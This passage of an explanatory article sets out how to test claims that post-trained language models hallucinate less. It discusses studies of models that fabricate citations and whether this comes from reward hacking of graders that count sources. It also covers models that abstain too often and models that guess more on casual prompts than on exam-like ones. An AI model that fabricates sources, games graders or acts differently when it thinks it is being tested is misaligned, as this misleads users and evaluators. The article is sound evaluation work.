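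A general habit of answering would produce a broad rise in fabrication. All versions in a family share the same pretraining, so a lack of knowledge can't by itself explain why the later versions fabricate so much more. But the three base models gave a citation in only 5% to 21% of their responses, and a response without a citation can't contain a fabricated one, so their low starting figure isn't evidence of honesty.

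Changing only the prompt gives clearer evidence, because the model's knowledge stays the same. When the prompt asked for at least two citations, fabrication in post-trained models rose from 34% to 74%. Asking for a long answer without mentioning sources raised it only to 45%, so length explains just part of the increase. In three base models, the request for citations lowered fabrication from 9% to 1%, mostly because the models stopped citing. In a fourth, Qwen2.5-72B, fabrication rose from 48% to 72%, as it did in the post-trained models.

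Naboulsi also looked for a sign of fabrication in the activations of an 8-billion-parameter model. A probe trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on citations, with an AUROC of 0.43. A probe trained on citations from other questions reached 0.89, while one for question difficulty reached 0.52. The activations therefore carry information that could help a filter catch fake citations, though this doesn't show that the model recognizes them as fake.

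Finally, Naboulsi tested whether a careless grader would reward the behavior. He trained a simple preference model on four surface features: the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the cited authors and venues looked. The model ranked the post-trained response above the base model's in 86% of pairs from a model family it had not seen in training. When both responses had the same number of citations, the figure fell to 52%, close to chance. A grader that counts sources without checking them would therefore favor the models that fabricate more. The experiment does not show that any developer's reward model worked this way.

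Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but not proven, since post-trained models may simply be better at following an instruction to cite. Only an experiment that changes the reward during training could settle the question. Either way, the user sees much the same result, because training makes the model more willing to supply a citation and missing knowledge makes that citation false. A developer can check for habitual guessing by asking the same question with and without permission to abstain. In Naboulsi's study, a prompt that preferred uncertainty to a wrong citation cut the share of responses with any citation from 68% to 32%. If permission to abstain removes the fabrications and keeps the real citations, the model was guessing out of habit. Any fabrications that remain suggest errors the model can't detect.

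### Over-abstention and lost skill

To check for over-abstention, a developer can collect questions that the old model answers correctly ten times out of ten, then count how many the new model declines. If it declines more than a few in a hundred, it is abstaining too often.

The questions a model declines in an ordinary test also help show whether it has improved or just refuses more often. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the original models would have correctly answered, on average, 16% of the questions they declined after TruthRL training. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the figure was 29%. Qwen2.5-7B originally answered about 20% of PopQA questions correctly, so if it had declined questions at random, it would have lost a right answer about 20% of the time. The actual figure after TruthRL training was 8%, which is better than chance but less impressive than it looks without that comparison.

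A loss of general skill can look like over-abstention. Gao and colleagues' ternary-trained model gave fewer right answers on BIG-Bench Hard and also abstained more, so it may have lost the ability to solve those problems, or it may have abstained on problems it could still solve.

Requiring the model to answer, as Chen and colleagues did on PopQA, distinguishes a loss of ability from a shift towards refusal. If accuracy is still lower than before training, then training has damaged the model's ability to answer. The tests should cover mathematics, coding and following instructions, since a model can improve on trivia and get worse at other tasks. Neither October study tested these tasks, so their results don't show whether training made the models worse at them.

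### New subjects and longer answers

When testing the model on new subjects, the developer should keep the threshold that worked on the old ones. The threshold has failed to transfer if the model scores lower than it would by always abstaining, or if the accuracy of the answers it gives is below the threshold.

On NQ-Open, Terven and colleagues' selector got only 54% of its answers right at the 65% threshold and only 66% at the 85% threshold. Yet its AUROC was 0.79, well above the original P(True) score's 0.65. The selector could still rank answers on the new questions, but its probabilities were too high. Adjusting them on some graded questions from the new source might fix this, though it would not help if the AUROC were near 0.5.

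For long answers, the test should count true and false claims separately. If the share of false claims falls but the number of true ones falls too, the model may only be writing less or more vaguely. A test made up of short questions can also miss fabrication that increases when answers get longer. In Naboulsi's study, asking for a long answer was enough to raise fabrication in post-trained models, and a longer answer leaves more room for errors. Testing each model at several fixed lengths would show whether an improvement on short answers disappears in long ones.

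### Prompts that look like a test

A model may abstain when a prompt resembles an exam and guess when a user asks the same question casually. *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) compared exam-like and casual prompts on one open model, GPT-OSS-20B.

In one experiment, a test-like prompt required exactly three DOIs, the codes that identify publications, and allowed no hedging, while an everyday prompt allowed up to three DOIs or an admission of uncertainty. Under the everyday prompt, the model gave no DOI and said it was unsure in about 75% of cases. Under the test-like prompt, it gave exactly three in 35% of cases at medium reasoning effort and 25% at high. But only the everyday prompt permitted abstention, so the difference can't show that the model reacted to being tested. The experiment also checked only the DOIs' format, not whether they existed.

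In another experiment, Ahmed and colleagues used the same arithmetic problems with prompts that praised either caution or confidence. At high reasoning effort, the model solved 19 of 24 problems and gave four confident wrong answers when the prompt praised caution. When the prompt praised confidence, it solved 16 and gave eight confident wrong answers. The model also made fewer confident errors, two rather than four, when told that someone would review its reasoning, but that prompt also asked for written steps.

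These samples are too small to settle the question. When abstention rates are near 50%, chance can produce a gap between the prompts of up to about 28 percentage points with 24 questions per prompt, or about 6 points with 500. A better test would use several hundred questions and two prompts that differ only in their exam-like wording, with the same permission to abstain and the same scoring rule. More abstentions with the exam version and more wrong answers with the casual one would reveal the fault.

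### Graders that accept confident wrong answers

A model can also appear to improve because its wrong answers have become more convincing. Suppose the old and new models each give 40 wrong answers. If the grader marks 5% of the old model's wrong answers as correct and 30% of the new model's, it will count 38 errors for the old model and 28 for the new one.

A grader model can agree with human graders more often overall and still mark more wrong answers or abstentions as correct. Zhang and colleagues checked five grader models against human labels on 300 responses. Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with the labels 95% of the time but marked eight wrong answers or abstentions as correct. The smaller gpt-oss-20b agreed only 91% of the time but made that mistake once, and most of its other errors were rejections of correct answers. Zhang and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b for the final results and a different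 model to grade answers during training, so that a model that had learned to exploit its training grader would gain less in the test.

Strict graders cause the opposite problem by marking right answers as wrong. Terven and colleagues graded answers by matching them to a list of accepted wordings, then had ChatGPT propose labels for 150 responses and one person review those labels. The matching had rejected 40 right answers and accepted no wrong ones. Correcting these errors barely changed the selector's lead on TriviaQA.

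A grader can also change during a study. Naboulsi used a language model with web search to check citations that databases could not confirm. Partway through, the share it labeled fabricated rose from 37% to 49% and stayed there, although the mix of citations was nearly the same. Grading the same sample at the start and end of the study would expose such a shift.

To test for leniency, people who don't know which model wrote each answer can check a sample of the accepted answers from both models. More errors in the new model's sample than in the old one's would show that the grading was more lenient towards the new model.

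### A minimum report

An outsider can judge a claim of fewer hallucinations if the developer publishes the following for the old and new models, tested on the same questions:

1. the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, with the exact prompts and whether the models could search the web
2. the old model's curve with the new model's result marked on it, and the confidence signal behind the curve
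3. accuracy when the prompt requires an answer
4. the share of reliably known facts that each model declines
5. results on a subject absent from training, at an unchanged threshold
6. true and false claims per long answer
7. results with exam-like and casual wording, under the same scoring rule
8. scores on general tests of mathematics, coding and instruction following
9. how often the grader wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects each model's answers, according to human checks
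10. the number of questions and training runs, with margins of error

A one-line summary should give the new model's counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, along with the old model's counts at the same coverage. For the cautious model in the example, both sets would be 47 right, 13 wrong and 40 abstentions.
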